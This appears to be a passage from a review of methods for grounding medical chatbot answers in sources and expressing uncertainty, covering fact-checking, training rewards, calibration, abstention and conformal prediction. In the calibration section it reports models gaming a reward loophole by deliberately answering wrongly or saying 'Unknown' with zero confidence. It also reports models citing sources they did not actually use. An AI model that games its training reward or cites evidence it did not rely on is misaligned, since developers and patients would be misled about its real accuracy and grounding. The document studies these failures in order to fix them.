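The model also checks claims against the question, so it doesn't reject a detail about the patient just because no guideline mentions it. But it has no third verdict for medical claims that the guidelines don't cover.

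Medical experts compared GPT-4o's answers before and after checking.

| Questions | Number | Answers improved | Answers made worse | False claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to design the system | 50 | 20% | 8% | 78% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| Real cases from a hospital tumour board | 40 | 50% | 7.5% | 46% |
| Neurology | 65 | 7.7% | 3% | 52% |

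The system missed about half of the false claims on every set except the one used to design it. It helped most with the tumour board cases, in which specialists plan a real patient's cancer treatment and no single guideline passage contains the whole answer.

The paper's summary reports gains of "up to" 50% in answer quality and 80% in detecting hallucinations (invented statements), but these figures come from different models and different questions. GPT-4o achieved the 50% on the tumour board cases, where it detected only 25% of hallucinations. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, achieved the 80% on the questions used to design the system. Only about 1% of the 519 claims in GPT-4o's tumour board answers were hallucinations, so its detection rate there is based on about five hallucinations.

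Vladika and colleagues compared more models on AMEGA, a set of 20 patient cases with 1,337 marking criteria based on guidelines. They also tried self-refine, a simpler method in which the model criticises its whole answer and then rewrites it.

| Model | Score before | Gain from fact-checking | Gain from self-refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | +4.4 | +0.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 21.8 | +2.4 | +1.0 |
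| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | +1.6 | +1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 25.4 | +1.1 | +2.9 |

Fact-checking raised the smallest model's score four times as much as it raised GPT-4o's, and brought the smallest model close to GPT-4o's starting score. This could help a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers. Self-refine worked better for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o also marked the answers and may have favoured its own revisions. Gemini's low scores may reflect prompts that the team had tuned for OpenAI's models.

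Size isn't everything, though. On the prostate cancer questions, checking improved 4% of the answers from OpenBioLLM-70B, another medical model, and made 10% worse.

Fact-checking links each claim to a guideline passage, which self-refine doesn't do, and for a large model this may be the better reason to use it. GPT-4o's first choice of the passage that best matched a claim was right 75% of the time, and its top three choices included the right passage 92% of the time. A product that showed only one passage per claim would therefore show the wrong one for about a quarter of claims.

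### Rewarding support during training

Rewards based only on whether an answer is correct give a model no credit for a good citation. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tests how such rewards affect a model that can search.

The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that could search guidelines, drug labels, a database of medical facts, and PubMed summaries. Before answering, the model had to write a short evidence summary and cite the retrieved passages by number. The researchers first trained it on about 38,000 worked examples, which they had filtered for correct answers and good support. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, using different rewards for different copies of the model.

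The main measure is the "fabrication rate". A claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation, or if none of the passages it cites supports it. "Unsupported" would be a better word, because the passages, unlike fabricated references, are real, and the claim may be true.

| Training | Right answers | Claims without a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Then rewarded for the final answer alone | 74.6% | 31.8% |
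| Then rewarded for support as well | 75.1% | 4.7% |

Rewarding only the final answer made the model more accurate but nearly doubled its unsupported claims. In one example, the patient was a man with newly diagnosed diabetes who had survived a heart attack. The model correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin, but it stated from memory that empagliflozin cuts major cardiovascular events by 38%. In the trial, empagliflozin reduced cardiovascular deaths by 38% and major cardiovascular events by 14%. The reward did not penalize this mistake because the recommended treatment was right.

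The improved reward adds up several parts:

Reward = A × G + 0.5F + 0.2V − 0.1C

- **A** is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- **F** measures support. A separate, smaller model rates from 0 to 1 how well each claim follows from the passages it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, F is the average. If even one doesn't, F is −0.5.
- **G** is a gate, equal to 1 if F is positive and 0 otherwise.
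- **V** is the share of searches that returned something relevant.
- **C** is the share of the eight-search allowance that the model used.

Suppose the model makes three relevant searches. If its answer is right and every claim scores 0.9, it earns 1 + 0.45 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 1.61. If the answer is right but one claim has no support, the gate removes the credit for accuracy, and the total is 0 − 0.25 + 0.2 − 0.04 = −0.09. A wrong answer whose claims all score 0.9 earns 0.61. A well-supported wrong answer therefore earns more than a correct answer with one unsupported claim. The wrong answer still gives the reader accurate evidence to check it against.

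The gate accounted for much of the reduction in unsupported claims. Without it, 12.8% of claims lacked support, even though the model still earned points for F. Removing every reward for support brought the figure back to 28.5%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged whether citations supported claims. A different program had graded the model in training, so the model wasn't simply learning to satisfy that program's criteria. Two doctors also checked a sample of 300 cited claims and found a similar gap, with 29.9% unsupported under the answer-only reward and 5.2% under the improved one. For a 14-billion-parameter version of the model, the figures were 30.5% and 4.3%.

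It is less clear how much a leading chatbot would gain from this training. GPT-4o, with the same search tools but without the training, left 8.8% of claims unsupported and answered 84.3% of questions correctly. The method also needs questions with a known right answer, which many patients' questions don't have. A company could also give F too much weight. Doubling it lowered accuracy by about a point and made the model hedge more.

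### Whether the model used the source it cites

A model may cite a source that supports a claim without having taken the claim from that source. It could recall that ibuprofen and sertraline raise the risk of bleeding, then cite whichever retrieved document agrees. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) call such a citation correct but unfaithful. They examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B to find out what makes it cite.

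The researchers gave the model simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, together with a one-sentence document. The document contained the answer in one run and an unrelated fact in the other. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation.

The model seemed to rely heavily on matching names. If "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, early parts of the model marked the name as a match, which made a later citation more likely. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences on the citation. The citation may therefore come from a process that runs in parallel with answering and doesn't depend on where the answer came from. In a medical system, such a model might cite a paper on sertraline and sleep for a claim about bleeding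 because both mention sertraline.

But the experiment made name-matching look like a sensible strategy, because the unrelated documents were about other subjects and a shared name was usually enough to identify the right one. A document about Uganda that didn't mention its capital would have been a better test. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how often it ignored the document. They studied only one small model and didn't ask it medical questions.

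Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with passages meant for other questions. The model rewarded only for its answers lost about 5 percentage points of accuracy, while the one rewarded for support lost about 17. These drops are approximate because the scores with the original passages seem to come from a larger set of questions. Even so, the first model had evidently been answering mostly from memory and citing documents that had little effect on its answers.

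A reader who only wants to check one claim may not care how the model arrived at it, provided the source supports it. How the model arrived at the claim matters more when medical advice changes, because a model that answers from memory can keep giving the old advice after its developer has added the new guideline to the collection.

### Evaluations of products for clinicians

OpenEvidence, the best-studied product that builds its answers around sources, retrieves documents from a curated medical collection and cites them. The company reports that more than 40% of US physicians consult the product daily, according to the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*. Its chief executive calls it a search engine that always provides sources (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026, *OpenEvidence*).

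The sources that OpenEvidence cites seem to exist. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations from its answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the sources supported the claims. A busy doctor is unlikely to check this, because the answers averaged 33 citations each.

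*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search on. The study used 620 real questions from physicians. In June 2026, 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written which.

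For each system, the researchers subtracted the percentage of comparisons it lost from the percentage it won. OpenEvidence scored +25 points for accuracy and +39 for source quality, its largest lead. Many comparisons were ties. Against GPT-5.5, for example, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's accuracy 45% of the time and GPT-5.5's 15%.

The result for source quality is weaker than it looks, because the physicians in the main analysis had to judge which answer had more authoritative sources from the text alone, without seeing the citations. Feng and colleagues hid the citations because citation style might reveal which system had written an answer. A smaller group who saw them gave broadly similar ratings, but the median time per comparison was about two minutes, which is hardly enough to read two answers and open their sources. Physicians also barely agreed on which answer was easier to verify,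 with an agreement score of 0.09, where 0 is chance.

The study also isn't fully independent, because OpenEvidence supplied the questions from its own platform and ran the survey, although no author is affiliated with the company. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians contacted completed the survey. About half of the respondents were registered users, and the lead was smaller among the rest. It was also smaller, though still present, on questions from HealthBench.

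Another 2026 comparison reached the opposite conclusion. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that researchers at NYU Langone found that general models outperformed both OpenEvidence and a rival product from UpToDate. Twelve physicians rated answers to 100 real clinical questions for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, but not for sources. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging flawed methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest, but the researchers stood by their work. Spichak also reports that OpenEvidence paid the physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues.

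One study took its questions from OpenEvidence's platform and the other from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. Doctors may ask different kinds of questions on each, so both results could be right. Neither study shows how often a product's citations support its claims, which an audit like SourceCheckup could measure.

### Cost, coverage and the document collection

Retrieving documents once, before writing the answer, is the cheapest way to cite real sources. MedCite adds a search for every statement and uses a language model to sort the results. A smaller program trained to judge whether a source supports a statement can sort them at lower cost, with almost the same recall but 55% precision instead of 61%. Atomic fact-checking processes about ten times as much text as producing the first answer alone, so the reader waits longer and the company providing the answers pays more.

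Training shifts much of the computing work to the developer. Chen and colleagues' reinforcement learning took about 55 hours on eight high-end processors. Their trained model doesn't need a separate checker, but it makes nearly three searches and takes about 8 seconds per question, compared with one search and 4.5 seconds for the untrained model.

The choice of documents limits all these systems. Vladika and colleagues' main collection held guidelines on prostate and breast cancer, which would not help someone asking about ibuprofen. PubMed covers far more, but much of it is research on narrow questions, and many full papers are behind paywalls. A wider collection also gives the search more chances to pick a paper that is merely similar.

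Answer quality can also depend on location. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions and stated where they worked. They rated about 88% of the searches as completely or almost entirely accurate, but answers for the United States matched management guidelines better than those for other countries. The clinicians rated their own searches and there were only 80 evaluations, so the study offers early evidence of a gap but can't establish its size.

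Training a model to rely on its sources makes the quality of those sources more important. When Chen and colleagues replaced the sources with irrelevant passages, the model with the best-supported claims answered 58.5% of questions correctly, while the one that made little use of its sources answered 69.4% correctly. Developers who train a model this way therefore also need a way to detect failed searches, so that the answer can include a notice that the search found nothing relevant.

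## Methods for expressing uncertainty accurately

An answer can have a good source for every claim and still sound far too certain. Methods for correcting this range from adding one sentence to the prompt to retraining the model on thousands of patient records.

### Telling the model to hedge

The easiest method is to instruct the model to hedge when it is uncertain. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, using short factual questions with open answers about general knowledge, not medicine.

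To measure how confident hedged sentences sound, the researchers first had four large models write sentences at five levels of confidence. Crowd workers rated how confident 10,000 of these sounded, from 0 to 100. The researchers discarded careless ratings and used some of the rest to train a small scoring program. Its scores for new sentences typically differed from the average human rating by about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5's scores.

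They then put the same questions to each model with and without the instruction. These are the results on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts:

| Model | ECE, plain prompt | ECE, told to hedge | AUROC, plain prompt | AUROC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
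| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

With a one-sentence instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's wording became a fairly good indicator of its errors. This fits earlier evidence that chat models often have some information about their uncertainty but don't express it unless prompted. GPT-5 barely changed, so developers can't assume the instruction will work on a new model. GPT-5's hedges became more accurate when it reasoned before answering, which added about 1,000 tokens per question.

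Some of the improvement may have come from refusals, which leave readers without an answer. The AUROC figures count a refusal as zero confidence and the ECE figures exclude refusals, so a model could improve on both by refusing the questions it was likely to get wrong.

### Training the model to hedge by default

Few patients would think to add such an instruction, so Tao and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to hedge without being told to. They asked it 200 questions ten times each and used the disagreement among its answers to assign each question one of five confidence levels. Larger models had written sentences expressing the correct answer with each level of confidence, and Qwen3-8B was trained to imitate those that matched its own. The researchers used people's ratings of hedges only to build the scoring program, so the ratings did not directly shape the training.

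On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, training lowered the ECE from 0.44 to 0.28 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.73. The instruction alone gave an ECE of 0.41 and an AUROC of 0.57. On SimpleQA, the instruction did better, with an AUROC of 0.66 compared with 0.58 after training, which is odd because the training questions came from SimpleQA. Training requires only two consumer graphics cards, and the trained model answers each question only once.

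Both methods are designed for an average reader, but individual readers may interpret the same wording differently. Tao and colleagues note that people could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% confidence or 70%.

### Rewards that make honesty the best strategy

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately as a number. Let c be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A suitable reward is 1 − (c − y)², which is 1 minus the Brier score for that answer.

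Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 0.7, it scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 when right and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 when wrong, for an average of 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. If it states 1.0, it scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, for an average of 0.70. For any stated confidence c, the average is 0.79 − (c − 0.7)², so the model lowers its average by stating any confidence other than 0.7. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

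The reward has a loophole. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states zero confidence earns 1 − (0 − 0)² = 1, more than any honest attempt at a hard question. Rewarding correctness as well closes it:

| What the model does (70% chance of being right if it tries) | 1 − (c − y)² | y − (c − y)² |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, states 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Tries, states 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Tries, states 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
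| Answers wrongly on purpose, states 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Under the second reward, a model that has probability p of being right and states p as its confidence receives an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This is never below zero and rises with p, so the model gets the highest average reward by giving its most probable answer and stating its true confidence.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) showed that models do find the loophole. Tan, Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with different rewards on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed paragraphs needed to answer some of the questions.

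| Reward | Right answers, easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and calibration, equal weight | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and calibration, calibration doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Calibration only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Models trained to exploit the loophole sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. Doubling the calibration term changes the average reward for an honest attempt to p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model gains by giving up on questions it would probably get wrong. Accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones. A company that reported only such a model's calibration would make the model look better than it was.

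### What calibration rewards achieved

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced the combined reward y − (c − y)² in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, as part of reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They used RLCR to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on similar questions with missing paragraphs, and compared it with a copy rewarded only for correctness.

The ordinary copy had an ECE of 0.37, and its confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. Answers grew from 92 tokens to 249 because the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. Without that analysis, the RLCR model used 113 tokens and had an ECE of 0.09, which may be a better trade-off for a busy product. Telling the ordinary copy to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE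 only to 0.34.

On six other question sets, RLCR's average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary copy. This is much better, but RLCR's confidence was still badly misplaced on unfamiliar subjects. Most of the tests used short open answers, a few were multiple choice, and none was specifically medical.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) included a medical test in *Rewarding Doubt*. Their reward is the logarithm of c, the model's stated confidence, for a right answer and of 1 − c for a wrong one. This is a proper scoring rule that penalizes confident errors severely. A model that states 99% and is wrong loses about 4.6 points, while one that states 70% and is wrong loses 1.2. The researchers fixed each answer before the model stated its confidence, so the training could change only the confidence.

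One study trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on trivia and then tested it on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams.

| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, open answers | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 63% | 63% |
| MedQA | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 51% | 52% |
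| Common sense, multiple choice | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 69% | 72% |

The medical result is encouraging because the model was not trained to state its confidence on medical questions. But an AUROC of 0.66 is modest, and ECE did not improve on the common-sense questions, so good calibration doesn't carry over automatically. Training took seven days on one processor, and the trained model needs only a few extra tokens to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 10. The researchers tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots.

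They also trained the model on questions with several correct answers and had it state a separate confidence for each one. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to about 0.1. A reply to a patient usually contains several claims, so it similarly needs a separate confidence for each.

### Why confidence can stay bunched near the top

Later work has found limits to these rewards. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR on maths problems. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise. The model had learned to move its usual confidence scores closer to its average accuracy, but it had not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

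The cause seems to be a lack of variety in the confidence levels that models state. Before this training, Qwen3-8B and two other models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model does, so a model that almost never states 30% is rarely rewarded for it, even when 30% would have earned more. On a harder set of problems, the trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1%, but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

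Damani and colleagues did see the AUROC rise, so the problem isn't universal. They started from a model trained only to predict text, and later training may narrow the range of numbers a model uses. That explanation is a guess, because the two teams also used different questions.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to train the model by imitation before reward-based training begins. The model attempts each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each attempt is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the attempt's score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, a right attempt gets (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8 and a wrong one gets (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3. The targets still average 0.6 across all the attempts. The researchers then pick equal numbers of examples at each confidence level, so the model practises giving low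 numbers as often as high ones. It learns its reasoning only from the right attempts.

On 16 sets of maths and general reasoning questions, this method improved calibration and separation for five kinds of reward while keeping accuracy similar. Its main drawback is that training requires generating 50 attempts per question.

Calibration learned on one subject is still hard to transfer to another. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), training with a Brier reward cut a model's expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia from 0.42 to 0.16, but on school maths problems that it had not trained on, the ECE stayed at about a third. AUROC on those problems rose from 0.54 to 0.67, so the model's confidence scores became better at separating correct from incorrect answers, even though they remained poorly calibrated.

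Other researchers are changing what the reward measures. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) shows that a model may state different levels of confidence in answers that mean the same thing. Its method therefore ignores stated confidence and rewards right answers for agreeing with one another and wrong ones for disagreeing. A patient would benefit only if software asked the question several times and reported how much the answers agreed. *RL-ARC* (2026) still uses stated confidence, along with the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

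### Confidence in reports and single sentences

These rewards require a program that can mark an answer right or wrong, which is easy for trivia but hard for a paragraph of medical advice. Two medical projects from 2026 give partial credit instead.

*CARE* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about medical images. The training scores open-ended answers by how much of the reference answer they cover. A separate reward raises the score for confidence in correct answers and lowers it for confidence in incorrect ones.

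*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) comes closer to what readers of a long reply need. Its model writes a report on a scan and gives a confidence score for the whole report or for each sentence, so that a radiologist can check the doubtful sentences first. Training compares this score with a quality measure between 0 and 1, such as how closely the report matches a radiologist's. An 80% score therefore means an expected quality of 0.8, which may not be the same as an 80% chance that a sentence is true, though a patient would probably read it that way.

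### Recognising that a case lacks evidence

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, trained models called ConfiDx to show what is missing when a diagnosis is uncertain, which a numerical confidence score doesn't do. The models read a patient's notes and give the most likely diagnosis with the evidence for it. They also indicate whether the notes meet the official criteria for that diagnosis and, if not, which criterion is unmet.

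In one case, the notes suggested acute liver failure. The criteria require that the patient has no history of cirrhosis, but the notes did not rule one out. ConfiDx gave acute liver failure as the likely diagnosis, with an explanation that the patient might instead have cirrhosis that had suddenly worsened, which needs different treatment.

The researchers collected diagnostic criteria from medical associations and used more than 24,000 hospital notes covering 12 heart, liver and hormonal diseases. A system of language models marked the evidence in each note, and medical experts checked the marking. The researchers then hid some of the evidence in half of the notes. They used about 17,000 notes to train four open models with 70 billion parameters each.

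| Test notes | Uncertainty recognition, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, same diseases | at most 0.06 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Same hospital, six new diseases | 0.05 on average | 0.47 on average |
| Another hospital, familiar diseases | not given here | 0.50 on average |

The models almost never detected missing evidence before training. Afterwards they detected it far more often, though much less reliably for new diseases. The scores appear to be the share of incomplete notes that a model flagged. If so, a second published score, which also penalises false alarms, implies that roughly a quarter of the best model's warnings were about notes with enough evidence.

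ConfiDx was much worse at explaining its uncertainty. Its explanations scored between 0.21 and 0.25 out of 1, up from an average of 0.02. It might therefore be better for a clinician to recheck the criteria after a warning than to rely on the stated reason.

Training raised diagnostic accuracy by more than two-thirds, from only about 20%. It required data preparation and ten high-end processors. When the researchers used only a tenth of the training notes, the uncertainty score fell to 0.15. When they repeated that tenth until the training set was back to its full size, the score was 0.53. A hospital might therefore get most of the benefit from far fewer annotated notes by repeating them in training.

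Commercial models did better than the untrained open ones on an easier version of the task. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and three others received 20 published case reports, along with the correct diagnosis and the criteria, and judged whether the evidence was sufficient. Their accuracy was 45% to 65%. ConfiDx scored 80% to 90% on these and another 15 reports. Those commercial models are now old, and with 20 reports, a single judgement changes a model's accuracy by five percentage points.

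Sui, Rosen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The value of doubt*, a commentary on the study, that this kind of training could make models more useful to doctors. The method produces free text, so it has passed a more realistic test than multiple choice. But its input is a professional's note averaging 1,640 words. A patient's two-line message omits nearly everything in the criteria, so a model trained this way might flag almost every patient message as incomplete. For patients, the useful next step is to find out which missing fact matters.

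### Detecting questions that need a follow-up

In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a detector for questions that are too vague to answer safely. One of their examples is "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?", which leaves out the person's age, conditions and other medicines.

The detector reads the model's internal values just after the model has processed the question, before it writes anything. The researchers trained a simple formula on these values to tell original medical exam questions from vaguer versions written by GPT-4o, which mostly removed details or replaced them with general words. The formula gives each question a score from 0 to 1, and the system asks for more information if the score is above 0.5.

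A user's question about how to treat an itchy rash on the arm scored 0.82, so the system asked for details. When the user added that the rash had appeared after they tried a new scented lotion, and that they had no swelling or fever, the score fell to 0.39 and the model recommended treatments for an allergic reaction.

The formula separated vague questions from clear ones almost perfectly in most tests, with AUROCs from 0.89 to 1.00. Some of this accuracy may have come from differences in length or style rather than missing facts, because the original exam questions describe a patient in detail. The formula needed only 960 training examples and added less than a tenth of a second per question.

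Asking for clarification raised accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points across four small open models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one set rose from 48.6% to 59.4%. Its accuracy was 51.7% when it had to judge for itself whether the question was ambiguous.

This test favours systems that ask for clarification, because every question in it was vague and the patient's "reply" was the original exam question with all the details restored. A system that asked for clarification every time would have scored at least as well, so the gain does not measure the burden of needless questions. Real patients may not know the missing fact, or may stop replying. In the rash example, the system requested age, duration, symptoms, medical history, medicines and recent exposures in one message, which is a lot to ask of a patient.

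The detector also needs access to a model's internal values, so OpenAI or Google could build one into their own products, but a hospital that uses their models through a developer interface could not.

### When asking is better than hedging

Suppose 100 people send a chatbot the same short question, and the usual advice is right for 70 of them. The other 30 have a condition they didn't mention. A perfectly calibrated model could give the usual advice with 70% confidence, and 30 people would still get the wrong advice. If it asked about the condition first and everyone replied accurately, it could advise all 100 correctly.

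If the 70% reflected conflicting studies instead, no reply from a patient could help, and the model should hedge.

In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) tested a way to tell whether a model's uncertainty comes from an unclear question or from missing knowledge. They asked a model each question ten times and had a second model analyse why the answers disagreed. Asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, the first model sometimes named Robert Borden, who served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, who took over from him. Both answers used correct facts, so the second model attributed the disagreement to the question. When answers contradict each other on the facts, the cause is more likely to be missing knowledge.

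When the researchers then clarified the questions, uncertainty dropped sharply for those the second model had labelled ambiguous but hardly changed for those where it had attributed the uncertainty to missing knowledge. The tests covered open and multiple-choice questions on general subjects, so how well the method would sort medical questions is unknown. The method also needs at least 11 model responses to decide whether to ask one question.

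A chatbot should ask a follow-up question, such as whether the person has ever had an ulcer, only if the person probably knows the answer and it could change the advice. It should still give urgent advice first. For example, someone who has taken sertraline and ibuprofen and mentions black, tarry stools needs urgent care whatever their history, so the chatbot should tell them that before asking anything.

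### Declining to answer

If a clarifying question can't resolve a model's uncertainty, the model can abstain. The simplest method is for software to show an answer only when the model's confidence is above a cut-off. The drawback is that some questions go unanswered, and how many depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The three imaginary models from the discussion of calibration, each right on 130 of 200 questions, show how much this matters:

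| Stated confidence | Cut-off | Questions answered | Right among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on half the questions, 60% on the rest | 75% | 100 | 70% |
| 65% every time | any | all or none | 65% if all |
| 99% when right, 90% when wrong | 95% | 130 | 100% |

A cut-off raises the first model's accuracy by five percentage points but withholds half its answers, including 60 correct ones. It does not help with the second model, and it works perfectly with the third if the developer knows where to set it.

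Calibration rewards and abstention are closely related. Kalai and colleagues proposed a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers, which makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above a threshold t. Tan and colleagues proved that adding up such scores over many thresholds produces a reward for reporting confidence honestly.

RLCR's reward is a special case of their result. A model that states confidence c counts as having agreed to answer at every threshold t from 0 to c, and each threshold has a weight of 2(1 − t). A right answer earns 1 point at each threshold, for a weighted total of 2c − c², or 1 − (1 − c)². A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points at each threshold, or 2t after weighting, for a total of −c². These totals equal RLCR's reward, y − (c − y)².

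A developer who trains a model with this reward therefore doesn't have to choose a confidence threshold in advance. The same model could answer questions about a sprained ankle when its confidence is at least 60%, and questions about drug interactions only when it is at least 95%. This works only if its confidence is accurate for both subjects, and the tests on unfamiliar questions give reason to doubt that.

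It is also unclear how to score a model that correctly recognises a question as unanswerable. Tan and colleagues ask whether it should reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with almost no confidence. The first is clearer for a patient, because even a guess at 2% confidence suggests a possible diagnosis.

### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction offers an alternative to abstaining. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90%. One version for multiple-choice questions works like this:

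1. The developer collects 99 questions with known answers and has the model answer each one 20 times.
2. For each question, the developer records how often the model chose the right option.
3. The developer ranks these 99 shares from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 20%.
4. For a new question, the model again answers 20 times, and the software returns every option that it chose at least 20% of the time.

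If the model is asked 20 times which painkiller is safest with sertraline and chooses paracetamol 13 times (65%), naproxen 5 times (25%) and ibuprofen twice (10%), the set contains paracetamol and naproxen but not ibuprofen.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new question is no different in kind from the 99 old ones, its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it takes one of the first 90, and so falls within the cut-off, is at least 90%. The argument doesn't require the model to be accurate or well calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

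The guarantee requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, as if they had all been drawn from one shuffled pile. If a developer sets the cut-off with exam questions and then applies it to patients' messages, this assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds. The same can happen when the developer updates the model or patients start asking about a new disease.

Testoni and Calixto tested a version of the method on exam questions from six common specialties, with a target of 90%.

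| Model | Sets containing the right answer | Average options per set | Lowest specialty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 1.18 | 91.0%, gastroenterology |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 1.40 | 86.2%, infectious diseases |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 1.08 | 83.3%, infectious diseases |

Llama-3.1-70B missed the target in every specialty. Testoni and Calixto attribute this to overconfidence and a poor match between the questions used to set the cut-off and the test questions. OpenBioLLM-70B met the target overall but not in infectious diseases. The guarantee allows this because it applies only to the average over all questions. A method could meet a 90% target by covering nearly every easy question and far fewer of the hard ones, and a patient with a hard question would have no way of knowing that coverage was lower for it.

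The method needs 20 responses per question, and it returns more than one answer when the model is unsure. If none of DeepSeek-R1-70B's sets was empty, its average of 1.18 options means that at most 18% of them had more than one. For a patient, a set such as "paracetamol or naproxen" could be worse than no answer, because naproxen is an NSAID and carries the same kind of bleeding risk as ibuprofen. Sets are probably more useful as input to software, which could show an answer when the set contains one option and refer the question to a pharmacist when it contains several.

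The test also depended on having four answer options. A free-text reply about sertraline has no such list, so a developer would first have to decide which differently worded replies count as the same answer.

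## How patients and clinicians respond to sources and hedges

Sources and hedges help readers only if they lead to better decisions. Many studies instead measure how much people trust an answer, because that is easy to ask, but more trust helps only when the answer is right.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and readers follow half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. If adding links raises both shares to 70%, readers follow 16 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. This would look like a success in a trust survey, although readers are no better at telling which answers are right. A more useful signal would lead them to follow more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

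### An experiment with hedged medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedges improve decisions. They asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer unaided. Most participants also saw answers with links from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers based these answers on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot. Everyone could use any other resource.

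The AI answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw its answers without hedges. In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…"). A fourth group had no AI.

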